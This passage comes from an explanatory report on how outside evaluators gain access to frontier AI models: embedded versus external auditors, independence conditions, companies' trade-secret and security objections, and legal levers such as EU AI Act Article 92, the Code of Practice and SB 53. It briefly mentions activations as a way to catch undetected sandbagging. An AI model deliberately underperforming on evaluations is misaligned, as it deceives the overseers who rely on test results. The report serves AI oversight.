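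Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum of options. At one end, a few embedded evaluators get a lot of access, and at the other, many outside auditors get less access but have more independence. Embedded evaluators see more, but the company chooses them and they work on its premises. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch them work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies.

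The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for both deep access and independence. It says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that payment mustn't depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and publish what kind of access they have. The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them disagree in public.

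Refusing payment helps reduce the pressure on an evaluator, and METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts none for its risk assessments. But the Hugging Face report shows that an unpaid evaluator can still feel pressure because it wants to be invited back. A right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill would remedy that.

In the meantime, it makes sense to use both kinds of auditor. An embedded team with access to hidden states could look for possible problems, and outside groups with only an API could test whether those problems occur in the released model. The outside groups can't confirm everything, since some problems never appear in ordinary use, but a company would find it harder to influence several groups than one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that this work will achieve little if the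 findings have little effect on the company's decisions.

### Why companies refuse

Companies' main objection is that access could expose trade secrets. Full access to activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model, and even documents about training could help a competitor. Companies also worry about users' privacy and about evaluators leaking ways around safeguards.

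Evaluators attract attackers. METR lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably ask what would have happened if METR had been holding the company's model activations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* replies that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. The comparison works well for documents but less well for weights, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model, whereas copying a company's accounts doesn't let anyone run its business. This is a good reason to keep the weights on the company's machines, but a weak reason to refuse all measurements of the model's internals there.

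OpenAI's own conduct has also weakened the argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that assessors will get source code, training data and model checkpoints as each evaluation requires. A company that will show assessors its source code can't easily claim that the average score of a probe on layer 20 is too sensitive to share.

The other objection is practical, since staff have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release. The model may also change during a 20-day evaluation, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the company launches. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person, which would save some time. The burden could still be serious for small developers, but companies that earn billions from these models could mostly manage it if they made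 it a priority.

### What the law requires

The regulator with the strongest legal right of access is the European Commission's AI Office. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered isn't enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

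Article 92 doesn't mention activations or weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include reading hidden states, and a company could respond by offering to run the Commission's probe itself and send back the score. The article leaves the detailed arrangements, including how to choose the experts, to implementing rules, which are the natural place to specify what operations an evaluator may demand. Article 92 gives no rights to a university or nonprofit that the Commission hasn't appointed.

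The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers outside evaluators more directly, but only for companies that sign it. Charnock and colleagues report that it calls for "appropriate" access and describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories must also provide the model versions with the fewest safety measures and their reasoning text. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum that satisfies the Code. They mention activations only as something signatories may provide, for example to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

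What counts as appropriate can also change, because the Code refers to "best practice" and "the state of the art". Charnock and colleagues considered white-box access to be beyond the state of the art, partly because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. If Goodfire's work at OpenAI succeeds, that reason will no longer hold.

American law deals more with reporting than with access. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, the definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the attack began during an evaluation. SB 53 gives outside auditors no right to inspect a model. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring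 tools, but auditors check for bias by comparing how often a tool selects people from different groups, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. Some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI both cite in announcing their programmes, asks companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator can't enforce it if a company refuses access. Litigation may be a stronger route. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and about 80 other incidents, and a court can order a company to produce evidence it would never have shown an evaluator voluntarily.
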